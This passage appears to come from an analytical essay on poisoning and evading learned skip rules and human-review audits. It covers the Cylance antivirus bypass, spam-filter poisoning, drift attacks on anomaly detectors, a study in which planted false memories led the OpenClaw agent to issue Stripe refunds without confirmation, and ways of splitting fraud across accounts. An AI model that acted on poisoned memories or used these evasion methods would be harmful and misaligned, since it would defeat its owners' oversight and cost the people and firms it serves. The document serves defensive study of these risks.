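The antivirus company Cylance used a neural network to score files from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most benign). In July 2019, two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber showed that they could make the software accept known malware by attaching text from an online game, without altering the malicious code. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the score for WannaCry, ransomware that had crippled hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545. The researchers also ran disguised malware on a test machine, and Cylance's software did not stop it.

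The researchers blamed Cylance's handling of false alarms. They found that it had whitelisted certain families of legitimate programs, and they took their text from a game on that list. KuppingerCole's analyst commentary *How to Train Your AI* describes a second machine-learning model for popular games, supposedly added because the main model produced too many false alarms. Resemblance to a trusted game outweighed the evidence of malice. An exception for one exact game file would not have covered altered malware, but Cylance's model had learned to approve files based on features that any file could carry.

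The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US clearing house for software vulnerabilities, confirms the flaw and that Cylance had made unusual design choices to achieve whitelisting, though it doesn't discuss the motive. Vice reports that about 84% of the malicious files got through, while SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* cites Skylight's figure of almost 90% of 384 samples. Cylance measured a rate of 50% in its internal tests. The CERT Coordination Center concluded that an attacker would need little effort in either case. Even at 50%, an attacker with three different pieces of malware would get at least one through seven times out of eight, if the results were independent.

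In its reply, BlackBerry (2019) disputed that the bypass was universal. It described a technique that defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and pointed out that its products had other defences. It announced three changes:

- controls to detect tampering with a file's features before they affect the score
- a stronger model that notices when some features carry disproportionate weight
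- removal of the features that were easiest to manipulate

Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, had told Vice that it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of some files.

Cylance issued the patch within three days of the disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center expected it to stop the text Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. The model favoured games because games had caused false alarms, so Adi Ashkenazy, one of the Skylight researchers, doubted that Cylance could remove the preference without bringing some of those alarms back.

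This case closely resembles an attack on a learned skip rule, because exceptions meant to spare users needless alarms gave the attackers a way past the software. But Cylance's own staff made those exceptions, and none of these accounts suggests that the software learned them from individual users' overrides. The attackers were researchers, and their demonstration harmed nobody.

### Good records built to be spent

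Credit fraudsters sometimes spend months or years earning the trust they plan to abuse. TransUnion's *How to Prevent Bust-Out Fraud*, a guide from a credit bureau, describes a borrower who obtains credit, uses it normally and repays reliably, then spends up to the limit with no intention of repaying. The borrower may be a real person or a synthetic identity, one the fraudster made up. Bust-out fraud exploits the practice of giving more credit to customers with a long record of repayment, who usually deserve it.

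A fraudster can buy part of that record. *Latest Card Fraud Scheme Focuses on Good Credit Histories* (CU Times, 2003) reported Visa's account of an alleged ring in Virginia that paid people for card accounts they had opened, then used the cards for some time to build a strong credit history and raise the limits. Investigators alleged that the ring took more than $5 million from banks and card companies.

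A TransUnion study put annualised losses from bust-out behaviour on bank cards at $1 billion. The *eCommerce Fraud Knowledge Guide* from Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants with disputed payments, cites TransUnion for the figures that about 0.02% of customers show the behaviour and that the average loss is $27,000.

Those figures imply an expected loss of 0.0002 × $27,000, or $5.40 per customer. If 99.98% of customers are honest, the group would easily pass the refunds desk's 99.5% approval bar. Yet a $2 review of every customer would pay for itself if it caught more than 37% of bust-outs before the money was gone. That may be difficult, because the fraudster has built a record that looks like an honest customer's.

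The rewards can justify years of preparation. Chargebacks911's *Bust-Out Fraud* describes one ring that cost financial institutions more than $200 million between 2003 and 2016, using 7,000 identities and over 25,000 cards. That is roughly $29,000 per identity and $8,000 per card. These figures don't subtract the cost of creating the identities and keeping up the payments, so they don't show the ring's profit.

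Estimates of the total loss vary widely. The same Chargebacks911 article mentions reports of up to $6 billion a year, and FICO's *Is Bust-Out Fraud Hiding as Bad Debt on Your Balance Sheet?* cites analysts who attribute 10% to 15% of banks' unsecured bad debt to bust-outs, or tens of billions of dollars a year. These estimates cover different kinds of lending, and FICO and Chargebacks911 sell services to companies worried about fraud. TransUnion's $1 billion is the only one of these totals from the organisation's own study, and it covers only bank cards.

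Part of the uncertainty comes from how lenders label bust-outs. FICO explains that lenders typically record them as ordinary defaults, because the fraudsters look like legitimate customers who could not pay. A model trained on confirmed fraud would then learn that customers with good records almost never commit fraud.

Bust-out fraud causes real losses, but it is only an analogue here because lenders base their trust on repayments, not on reviewers' overrides. The comparison applies to any skip rule that treats a good history as a reason to stop checking. The good behaviour in that history was genuine, so checking past decisions more carefully would not reveal the fraudster's plan.

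### False feedback to Gmail

Gmail users can override the spam filter by reporting a blocked message as "not spam". Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report large amounts of their own spam as legitimate. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large attempts to use such reports to shift the boundary the filter had learned between good and bad mail.

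This is the closest case here to an actual attack on a rule learned from human overrides, because each report reverses a verdict and the attackers expected the filter to learn from the reversals. Bursztein's account shows that attackers think poisoning is worth trying, but he does not say whether any of the four attempts worked, how many reports they involved or how much extra spam reached users.

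Gmail is also more exposed than many systems because anyone can open an account and start giving feedback. At the refunds desk, only employees approve and reject requests, so an attacker would have to take over a reviewer's account, bribe a reviewer or influence which requests reviewers see. If a company learns from its customers' feedback, its exposure is more like Gmail's.

False feedback can also make something harmless look bad. In 2017, according to Bursztein, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to try to lower its ranking. Similarly, attackers could target a skip rule with false complaints that send honest customers back to the review queue. This would lengthen the queue and could worsen approval fatigue, though it would not directly let fraud through.

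### Ruining a filter with correctly labelled mail

An attacker can poison a learned rule with correctly labelled examples. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested an attack on SpamBayes, a popular filter that learned from labelled mail. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrained the filter on everyone's messages. The attack emails were correctly labelled as spam, but they contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. After retraining, the filter associated those words with spam and began to block legitimate mail.

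SpamBayes gives each word a raw spam score that depends on how often the word appears in each kind of mail:

score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "invoice" appears in five of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09, which suggests that a message containing it is legitimate. If 101 attack emails containing the word are added to the training set as spam, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.68, which suggests spam. Most words are rare enough that a few messages can change their scores this way, and one email can contain a whole dictionary.

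Nelson and colleagues tested this on a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, the filter made so many mistakes on legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it. The attack took more effort than that percentage suggests, because the emails were extremely long. When they made up about 2% of messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

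A narrower attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing words likely to appear in it. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed 30% of the target's words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. Nelson and colleagues tried only 20 targets, so the percentage is approximate.

Earlier tests had found smaller effects. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes work from 2004 in which researchers at Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

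These attacks make a filter too strict, whereas an attacker exploiting a skip rule needs it to become too lenient. Nelson and colleagues found that their attack had little effect on how the filter handled spam. The attack could help a spammer indirectly if users turned the filter off in annoyance, much as some users of coding agents turn off permission checks. The researchers suggest that attack emails labelled as legitimate could get spam into the inbox directly, but they did not test this.

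Correctly labelled cases could still make the refunds desk more lenient. Suppose reviewers have rejected k of the m past requests in a segment. The segment reaches the 99.5% bar once it has 200 × k requests in total, so an attacker would need to add 200 × k − m harmless ones. A segment with 300 requests and three rejections would need another 300. Once reviewers had correctly approved them all, the segment would qualify with just as much fraud in it as before.

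Dilution takes many extra requests in a large segment with many rejections. The 6,000 requests outside the small-claims segment include 150 rejections, so an attacker would need to add 24,000 requests, and somebody would surely notice. A recall gate like REFINE's would resist dilution, although Chen and colleagues designed it for unmanipulated data.

### How far a minority of the data can move a detector

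If a system keeps learning, an attacker can also try to gradually change what it treats as normal. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can shift a simple detector of unusual web requests. The detector represents each request as a point in space, computes the average of past normal points, called the centroid, and flags any new request more than a distance R from it. It updates the centroid each time it accepts a request, and no person checks the accepted requests.

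An attacker who wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request can first send acceptable requests that lie just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the malicious one. Each shifts the centroid slightly in that direction, until the malicious request falls inside the boundary. Kloft and Laskov measure the centroid's displacement, D, in multiples of R. How fast D can grow depends on how much data the detector keeps and how much of its new data the attacker supplies. In the table, n is the number of points in the detector's memory at the start, i is the number of attack points, and ν (nu) is the attacker's share of new data.

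| Detector's memory | Attacker's share of new data | Displacement D | To reach D = 1 | To reach D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | All | At most ln(1 + i/n) | At least 1.7n attack points | At least 19n attack points |
| Fixed window of n points | All | i/n | n attack points | 3n attack points |
| Fixed window of n points | ν | On average, at most ν/(1 − ν) | ν above 50% | ν above 75% |

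A detector that keeps all its past data is hard to shift because each new point has less influence than the last. It also adjusts slowly when honest behaviour changes, so a company may prefer a fixed window of data despite the greater risk of poisoning. If the attacker supplies all the new data, a fixed window offers no lasting protection, and the detector shifts in proportion to the number of attack points.

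The limit in the last row arises because honest data pulls the centroid back. An attack point can lie at most one radius beyond the current centroid, so with a window of n points it moves the centroid by at most 1/n radii. Honest points are centred on the original position. When the centroid is D radii away, each honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The average movement per new point is therefore

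ν × 1/n − (1 − ν) × D/n

Movement stops when the two terms are equal, at D = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centroid by about 0.053 radii on average, and one who supplies 20% can move it by 0.25. Sending data for longer at the same share doesn't raise the limit. With a share of 5% and a window of 1,000 points, the centroid covers about 61% of the maximum distance in the first 1,000 new points, only about 50 of them from the attacker.

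The result relies on assumptions that favour each side. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows exactly how the detector works and what it has learned. On the other hand, they assume that honest behaviour stays centred in the same place, and at first that the detector accepts every honest point. If it starts rejecting honest points as the centroid moves, less honest data remains to pull it back. They therefore also analysed a detector that returns to a safe state when it rejects more than a share α of honest points. The limit becomes

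(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is about 0.058 radii instead of 0.053, so a small rate of false alarms makes little difference.

Kloft and Laskov tested their calculations on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary, so the detector had to shift only slightly to admit them. They calculated from these distances that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. When they simulated the most distant attack, it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, close to the predicted 15.2%.

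The relevant share is the attacker's share of the data that a particular rule learns from. Supplying 15% of all traffic on a busy website could be very expensive, but a rule may learn from only a small segment. Fifty requests are only 0.5% of the refunds desk's monthly total, but a fifth of a segment of 250. Narrow segments help a rule reflect local circumstances, but they also make it cheaper to poison.

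The same share of training data can give an attacker more influence over one model than another. An attacker could ruin SpamBayes with about 1% of its training messages because each message could alter the scores of tens of thousands of words, whereas each point sent to Kloft and Laskov's detector could move the centroid by no more than 1/n radii. Applying their limit to another kind of model would require a new calculation. Their detector is also only an analogue of a learned skip rule, because it learns from what it has accepted itself. It most resembles a refunds desk that counts automatic approvals as if people had made them.

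### False memories of routine refunds

AI agents that keep written memories may be much easier to mislead. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's email, files and accounts. It records facts and habits in files that it reads at the start of each session. In one attack, the researchers had the agent record a false habit of issuing refunds. When a later request referred to the usual refunds, the agent issued a batch of them through Stripe, a payment service, without asking for confirmation. Without the false record, it treated the same operation as a significant financial decision and asked first.

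The full experiment, published in April 2026, covered 12 harmful outcomes, including refund abuse, leaked medical records and deleted email. Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a real computer connected to Gmail and Stripe, and tested it with four language models. Each model faced 88 cases, 12 without poisoning and 76 with it, and the researchers repeated the set five times. They poisoned the agent's knowledge, its instructions about whom to trust and how to behave, or its library of skills, which can contain programs. False approval histories are a form of poisoned knowledge.

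An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. Refusing, asking a question or stalling counted as a successful defence. The success rate therefore measures how often the agent took a harmful action that checking with its owner might have prevented.

| Model | Harmful action, no poisoning | Harmful action, poisoned knowledge | False memory saved | Harmful action once false memory was in place |
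|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

These are averages over all 12 outcomes, and Wang and colleagues give no separate rate for refunds. The second column of results combines false entries in long-term memory with false statements made earlier in the same conversation. The last two columns cover only long-term memory. For the final column, the researchers put the false entry in the memory file themselves, to measure how often the agent acts on such an entry separately from how often it saves one.

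Opus 4.6 was the most resistant overall, partly because it declined to save a quarter of the false memories. Once a false memory was in its memory file, it took the harmful action 80% of the time. False statements within a conversation led to harm in only 40% of cases, even though an attacker could have written either.

At the refunds desk, an attacker might need hundreds of harmless requests to make a segment look routine. With OpenClaw, a written claim that refunds were routine was enough. OpenClaw did not check the claim against Stripe's records, which would have shown no such history. Wang and colleagues note that the agent could in principle detect this kind of false fact by comparing it with outside evidence. A false statement about whom the owner trusts is harder to check.

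The study shows what can happen after an attacker has reached the agent, but not how often attackers would reach it. The test software sent its messages through Telegram, a channel that owners use to give OpenClaw instructions, so a stranger would first need a way to get the agent to treat their text as an instruction or a fact. Wang and colleagues cite MINJA, an earlier attack that planted false memories using only ordinary queries, which suggests that attackers don't always need direct access to the memory file.

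The researchers used Stripe in test mode and controlled every account, so no real customer received an unauthorised refund. No reviewer had approved any earlier refunds. In this experiment on one agent, the attack forged the kind of history from which a skip rule would normally be learned, which makes it analogous to poisoning such a rule. A system that counted actual approvals in a protected log would prevent this forgery, but attackers could still influence the log's contents by submitting harmless requests.

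## Whether random review of skipped cases finds the errors

Even a log that nobody can forge contains no human verdict on the cases that a skip rule approved by itself. Holdout review supplies some of those verdicts by having people examine a random sample of skipped cases. The share sampled is the audit rate, q. Suppose the refunds desk audits 5% of small claims from known customers, the segment that qualified to skip review because reviewers missed most of its fraud. The segment has 4,000 claims a month, so auditors examine 200 of them. People who agree that past overrides can be wrong, and that attackers exploit them, still disagree about whether such a small sample can replace the human review that the rule removed.

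### Why the draw must be random and secret

Auditing a random sample of skipped claims lets the desk estimate how much fraud they contain. If every skipped claim has the same 5% chance of an audit, each audited claim represents 20 skipped claims, so auditors who find two frauds can estimate about 40 in the segment. Auditors who picked suspicious-looking claims might find more fraud, but they would learn nothing about the frauds that look ordinary, which are the ones the rule approves. The software can also add the audited claims to the log, each with a weight of 20, so that the rule is next fitted with new evidence about the segment.

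Claimants must be unable to predict which claims will be audited. If the desk audited every twentieth claim, a fraudster could work out the pattern and time claims to avoid it. The software should therefore decide at random whether to audit each claim after it arrives. Delays can also reveal an audit. If most refunds arrive within seconds, a fraudster whose refund is late can abandon the account before anyone asks questions. The desk could pay first and audit afterwards, but then it may not recover the money when it finds a fraud.

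Microsoft's phishing experiment suggests that auditors should not see the rule's verdict. If the desk mixes some flagged claims into the audit queue, auditors cannot assume that the software has approved every claim they see.

### The chance of catching an error

An audit catches a particular fraud only if the software draws it, with probability q, and the auditor recognises it, with probability r. The fraud therefore escapes with probability 1 − qr. If the draws and the auditors' judgements are independent, all of k frauds escape with probability (1 − qr)^k, so

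chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − qr)^k

The table applies this to the refunds segment, which has 40 frauds a month, at an audit rate of 5%.

| Auditors' catch rate, r | Chance of catching at least one of 20 frauds | Frauds recognised per month | Average number of frauds until auditors catch one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 2 | 20 |
| 80% | 56% | 1.6 | 25 |
| 25% | 22% | 0.5 | 80 |

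The 200 audits include about two of the month's 40 frauds. Auditors who use the same methods as the segment's former reviewers recognise a quarter of the frauds they see, or one every two months. They therefore reject 0.25% of the claims they audit, the same fraud rate that the log implied before the desk stopped reviewing. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it, because the auditors would still miss three quarters of the frauds.

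Auditors must therefore investigate each claim more thoroughly than the reviewers did. They could ask the courier for proof of delivery, or check whether several accounts share an address. The desk can afford this because it audits few claims. Auditing 200 claims at £10 each costs £2,000 a month, while ordinary review of the whole segment at £2 a claim costs £8,000.

Even good auditors need time to show that reviews should resume. If they recognise 80% of fraud, they reject 0.8% of claims on average, so the segment's approval rate is 99.2%, below the 99.5% bar, and reviews should resume. But if the desk judges the segment by one month's audits, the measured rate falls below the bar only when auditors find at least two frauds, which has about a 48% chance of happening. Over three months and 600 audits, they need to find at least four, and the chance rises to about 71%.

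A month with no frauds found is weak evidence of safety. If a share p of the claims is fraudulent and auditors recognise every fraud, n audits find nothing with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the fraud rate after n audits that find no fraud, and call this the rule of three. After 200 such audits, the segment's fraud rate could still be 1.5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% would take 600, or three months of audits. If auditors recognise only a share r of fraud, the bound is about 3/(nr), so with r at 25%, the fraud rate could be as high as 6% after 200 audits that find nothing.

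The rarer the harm, the more audits a company needs. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about one in 1,000 payments on Stripe's network. To show that a group of payments has a fraud rate no higher than that, a company would need about 3,000 audits that find no fraud. In the security operations centre where about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a true attack, the equivalent figure is 30,000.

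### Apple tasting

Learning theory also covers how much a system must inspect in order to learn. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that accepts or rejects items one at a time and gets feedback only on the items it accepts. The name comes from a toy problem, described in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), in which a packing plant wants to recognise bad apples by their appearance but can check an apple only by tasting it. Tasting corresponds to human review, and the plant faces the problem of selective labels because it finds out only whether the apples it tastes are bad.

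A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a learner needs M corrections before it classifies every claim properly, and perfect auditors examine a share q of the claims it skips. On average, the desk catches one in every 1/q wrongly skipped claims, so the learner skips about M/q of them before it has received all its corrections. Over T claims, the desk also carries out about qT audits, nearly all of them needless. If a missed fraud and a needless audit count equally, the total is

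M/q + qT

This is smallest when q = √(M/T), where it equals 2√(MT). With ten corrections and the segment's 4,000 monthly claims, the best audit rate is 5%. With the same ten corrections over a year of 48,000 claims, the best rate falls to 1.4%. If a missed fraud costs £20 and an audit costs £2, the best rate for the month rises to about 16%.

In this calculation, errors and audits together grow with the square root of the number of claims, so their share of all claims shrinks over time. *Apple Tasting* (2023) similarly counts a class of rules as learnable if a learner's mistakes, beyond those of the best rule in the class, grow more slowly than the number of cases. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner can meet this standard without randomness, which nearly all earlier methods relied on. The proof covers problems in which some rule in the class is always right and every inspection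 reveals the truth. At the refunds desk, auditors make mistakes and fraudsters change tactics, so the desk cannot safely let its audit rate shrink towards zero.

### When cheating stops paying

Fraudsters, unlike apples being tested for quality, may change their behavior and cheat less if they expect audits. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a model in which an inspector checks whether another party obeys the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and to detect any that occur as soon as possible. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, traces this branch of game theory to arms control in the 1960s and describes its current applications in auditing and insurance.

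Let G be the gain from a successful false claim and F the fraudster's loss if an auditor recognises it. A false claim succeeds with probability 1 − qr, so cheating stops paying when qrF is at least (1 − qr)G, or

q ≥ G / (r(G + F))

Suppose a false claim earns £20 if it goes undetected, and the desk closes any account it catches, so the fraudster loses the £60 paid for it. If auditors recognise 80% of fraud, the desk must audit at least 31% of claims to make cheating unprofitable. If they recognise 25%, it must audit every claim.

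At an audit rate of 5%, a fraudster who keeps claiming until good auditors notice collects an average of 24 refunds, worth £480 in total, from an account that cost £60. Losing the account is too small a penalty to deter this. But when auditors find one false claim, the desk could examine all the account's earlier claims and try to recover the money. If it recovered everything, the fraudster would lose the £60 spent on the account.

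When audits deter fraud, they rarely find any, so they can look like a waste of money. If a manager then cuts them, cheating becomes worthwhile again. The desk does better if it commits to an audit rate in advance. It can publish the rate as long as it doesn't reveal which cases will be drawn.

### Random inspections in customs

Studies of customs inspection show how much a random sample can help when fraud changes. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used several years of records from three African countries, known only as M, N and T. Customs officers there had inspected nearly every import, so the researchers could simulate inspecting fewer and still check what the system missed.

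The simulation began with a month of labelled records, then cut the inspection rate from 100% to 10% over the following weeks. One version inspected the imports that a model scored as most suspicious. The other let the model choose 90% of its inspections and chose the rest at random, so once the rate reached 10%, random inspections covered about 1% of all imports. Both versions updated the model each week with that week's inspection results. Each was scored on the extra tax it collected, as a share of the most that the same number of inspections could have raised.

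Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021) ran similar simulations in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, with a different model and a fourth country, C, and varied the random share of inspections from 0% to 100%. The table's revenue figures come from Kim and colleagues, and the best random shares come from Mai and colleagues.

| Country | Fraudulent imports | Revenue, targeted inspections only | Revenue, 10% of inspections random | Best random share of inspections |
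|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% | None |
| N | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% | None |
| T | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 10% |
| C | 1.7% | Not tested | Not tested | 20% |

In country T, the random inspections more than tripled revenue, although Kim and colleagues estimate that the randomly chosen goods themselves accounted for only about 1% of that revenue. The rest of the gain came from a better model. Trade in T changed quickly. For one type of goods, a country that supplied little in 2015 became the main source from 2017. Inspecting only the goods that the model already flagged produced no labels from which it could learn about this change.

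In country T, the fully targeted system inspected about 411,000 items over five years, from only 1,392 importers. A mixed system made the same number of inspections but used a tenth of them to explore, and that tenth alone reached 8,744 importers. Of the items that only the fully targeted system chose, 5.9% were fraudulent, below the country's average of 8.2%. Of the items that only the mixed system's model chose, 36.4% were fraudulent.

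One importer had made 59 declarations since January 2015, eight of them fraudulent, without being inspected. In August 2017, an exploratory inspection found a fraud worth $71 in extra tax. The updated model caught later frauds by the same importer worth $774 and $2,387. The mixed system inspected 1,652 importers who cheated occasionally, like this one, while the fully targeted system inspected 74.

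Mai and colleagues found the same collapse in country T. By the last six months, their targeted model was no better at finding fraud than picking imports at random. In country C, targeting alone worked best until 2018, when the pattern of trade changed and the version with 20% random inspections became the best. In countries M and N, where fraud changed less, they found that random inspections used up capacity without helping. Kim and colleagues' small gains there may reflect their different model and, in M, a higher inspection rate.

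Customs offices cannot know in advance whether their country's imports will stay stable or change. Mai and colleagues built a system that raises the share of imports inspected at random when new imports look unlike recent ones, and favours shares that have found more fraud in the past. On goods from importers new to country T, it secured 13.2% of the possible revenue, compared with 1.1% for targeting alone. In stable country M, however, it secured 56% of the possible revenue over the whole period, less than the 62% secured by targeting alone.

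These simulations favour random inspection in two ways. They assume that every inspection reveals the truth, so r is effectively 100%, and the importers in the records could not react to the simulated system. The records are also unusual. *GraphFC* (2023), another study of customs fraud, notes that inspection rates above 90% are rare, and fraudsters may behave differently where officers inspect nearly everything. The simulations also had more cases to sample. Exploring about 1% of country T's imports produced 41,100 inspections over five years, or about 685 a month, whereas 1% of the refunds segment is 40 claims a month.

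### Stripe's release of blocked payments

Stripe's data has the opposite gap from a skip rule's. It lacks outcomes for the payments that Stripe's fraud model blocks, because a payment that never happens cannot lead to a complaint. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained that Stripe let through a random share of the payments the model would have blocked and waited to see whether the cardholders disputed them.

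In Manapat's invented example, a model scores a million payments and would block 100,000. The company releases 5% of those, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that the model would block, so those 100,000 payments include about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds were among the payments the model approved. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. When the company trains its next model, it also weights each released payment by 20. Otherwise, the new model learns from data in which most of the obvious fraud is missing.

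Releasing all blocked payments at the same rate wastes money, because those with the highest scores are almost certainly fraud. Stripe released more payments near the cutoff, where the model was least certain, and fewer at the top. It then weighted each released payment by one divided by its chance of release. This keeps the estimate correct on average but can make it very unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one released counts as 10,000. Manapat reported that Stripe's first chart of precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window jumped as such payments entered and left the window.

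Repeated attempts are another difficulty, because ten payments tried in a row on the same card are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Manapat dealt with this by releasing or blocking the whole checkout session together. If the refunds desk randomly selects whole accounts at a rate of 5%, an account with 20 false claims has only a 5% chance of an audit. If it selects claims separately at the same rate, good auditors have a 56% chance of catching at least one of the 20. To find repeat offenders, the desk should select claims separately and examine the rest of the account after finding a fraud. It should still treat claims from one account as related when it calculates the margin of error.

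Stripe's practice shows that a company will knowingly accept losses to keep its data usable, but Manapat gave no figures for the fraud Stripe let through or the fraud that better models later prevented. Stripe also learned from cardholders which payments were fraudulent, while the refunds desk depends on its auditors to recognise a false claim.

### Cost, delay and large losses

Random audits are an inefficient way to stop individual frauds. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) proves that, under random sampling, the share of fraud detected rises in proportion to inspection capacity. Examining 5% of cases therefore finds about 5% of the fraud, if inspectors recognise all the fraud they examine. The customs results suggest that most of the benefit comes later, when the labels from these audits improve the choice of other cases to inspect.

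A company could instead audit the cases its model is least sure about. But Bouneffouf (2014), in *Exponentiated Gradient Exploration for Active Learning*, warns that learners which concentrate on borderline cases do not look for large regions that they confidently misclassify. The refunds segment is such a region, because its approval rate is well above the bar. In country T, replacing the random tenth of inspections with more sophisticated choices raised revenue only from 56.7% to between 57.5% and 57.7% of the maximum. That gain is small for the extra complexity, and a fraudster who understood the model might learn to avoid submitting cases it would be unsure about.

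Delay is a harder objection to answer. At an audit rate of 5%, 25 frauds occur on average before good auditors catch one, which takes nearly three weeks in the refunds segment. With auditors who recognise only a quarter of fraud, it takes two months. Small changes take longest to detect. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) tested this on artificial data, using a sudden change that affected 1% of possible cases. In one test, a monitor with few labels took an average of 18 steps to detect a change three times the size of the background noise, but 120 steps to detect one no larger than the noise. Raising the exploration rate from 0.2 to 0.8 delayed detection of the larger change from 18 steps to 25, probably because fewer labels then came from areas that already looked suspicious.

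Recent evidence from security operations does not establish how long it takes to detect errors there, because Sophos has not published the size of its audit sample and REFINE's tests covered only one round of learning.

Sampling more heavily where the stakes are higher makes better use of the same auditors. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) describes a ship with 5,000 containers, one of which may hold drugs or a weapon. If inspectors have a risk estimate for each container, using the estimates is more efficient than checking in random order. At the refunds desk, risk estimates learned from the log would miss what the log misses, so the size of the claim is a safer guide. The desk could audit 2% of claims under £20 and 20% of larger ones, then weight each audited small claim by 50 and each larger one by five. The estimated number of frauds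 would still be right on average, but one extra fraud found among the small claims would raise it by 50.

Auditing a larger share of claims is least useful against a single large loss. If the desk audits 5% of £5,000 refunds and its auditors recognise 80% of fraud, a fraudster who makes one such claim has a 96% chance of success. Even at an audit rate of 50%, the chance is 60%. The fraudster may never claim again, so what the desk learns from catching somebody else may come too late to prevent the loss. A fixed limit above which a person reviews every claim before payment gives more protection than a sample.

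## Whether limits contain the damage

A company that cannot find every error in a learned rule can still limit the damage each error does. An anomaly limit sends a case back to a person when its amount, frequency or change exceeds a fixed bound, whatever the learned rule recommends. Other limits restrict how far new data can change the rule. Both kinds reduce losses, but a determined attacker can get around many of them, and all of them delay honest customers.

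### What a cap leaves exposed

Suppose the refunds desk lets its rule approve refunds of up to £500, pays them at once and audits 5% of them afterwards. Auditors recognise 80% of the frauds they examine, and the desk then freezes the account. Each false claim therefore has a 4% chance of being caught, so a fraudster makes an average of 25 by the time auditors recognise one. At £500 each, the desk has lost an average of £12,500.

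If an audit takes five days, a fraudster who makes ten claims a day collects another 50 refunds in the meantime, worth £25,000, which brings the total to £37,500. This total is an average, and about one fraudster in 20 would make more than 73 false claims before submitting one that auditors recognise.

| Limits on one account | False claims paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| £500 a claim, immediate audit results | 25 on average | £12,500 |
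| £500 a claim, five-day delay, ten claims a day | 75 on average | £37,500 |
| £500 a claim, five-day delay, one claim a day | 30 on average | £15,000 |
| £500 a claim, £2,000 in total | At most 4 | At most £2,000 |

A limit on frequency makes the delay less expensive and gives auditors time to act. Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar limit when it returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks. Of these limits, only the cumulative one guarantees a maximum loss, and it doesn't rely on the audits, which have only a 15% chance of catching any of the four claims.

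Beyond the limit, the desk depends on its reviewers again. If they catch 80% of fraud, one false claim in five still succeeds. Honest customers reach the limits too. Someone who furnishes a flat and returns five items at £450 each would have to wait for a person to review the fifth. The review costs the desk only £2, but the wait may matter more than that to the customer.

### Splitting fraud among accounts

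A fraudster can avoid a per-account limit by using more accounts. Suppose they buy 50 accounts at £60 each and make four £500 claims from each on the same day. The accounts cost £3,000 and the claims bring in £100,000. Auditors later recognise about eight of the 200 frauds, but freezing those accounts saves nothing because the fraudster has finished with them. Fraudsters do sometimes work on this scale, as the bust-out ring that Chargebacks911 describes used 7,000 identities.

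The desk could instead apply the £2,000 limit to all accounts that share a device, payment card or delivery address. If the software links all 50 accounts, the loss falls from £100,000 to £2,000. If it finds only five groups of ten, the loss is £10,000, and the fraudster still makes £7,000 after paying for the accounts. The fraudster loses money once each group contains at least 34 accounts, because 34 accounts cost £2,040, which is more than the limit. Using more devices and addresses can keep the groups smaller, but it makes the attack more expensive.

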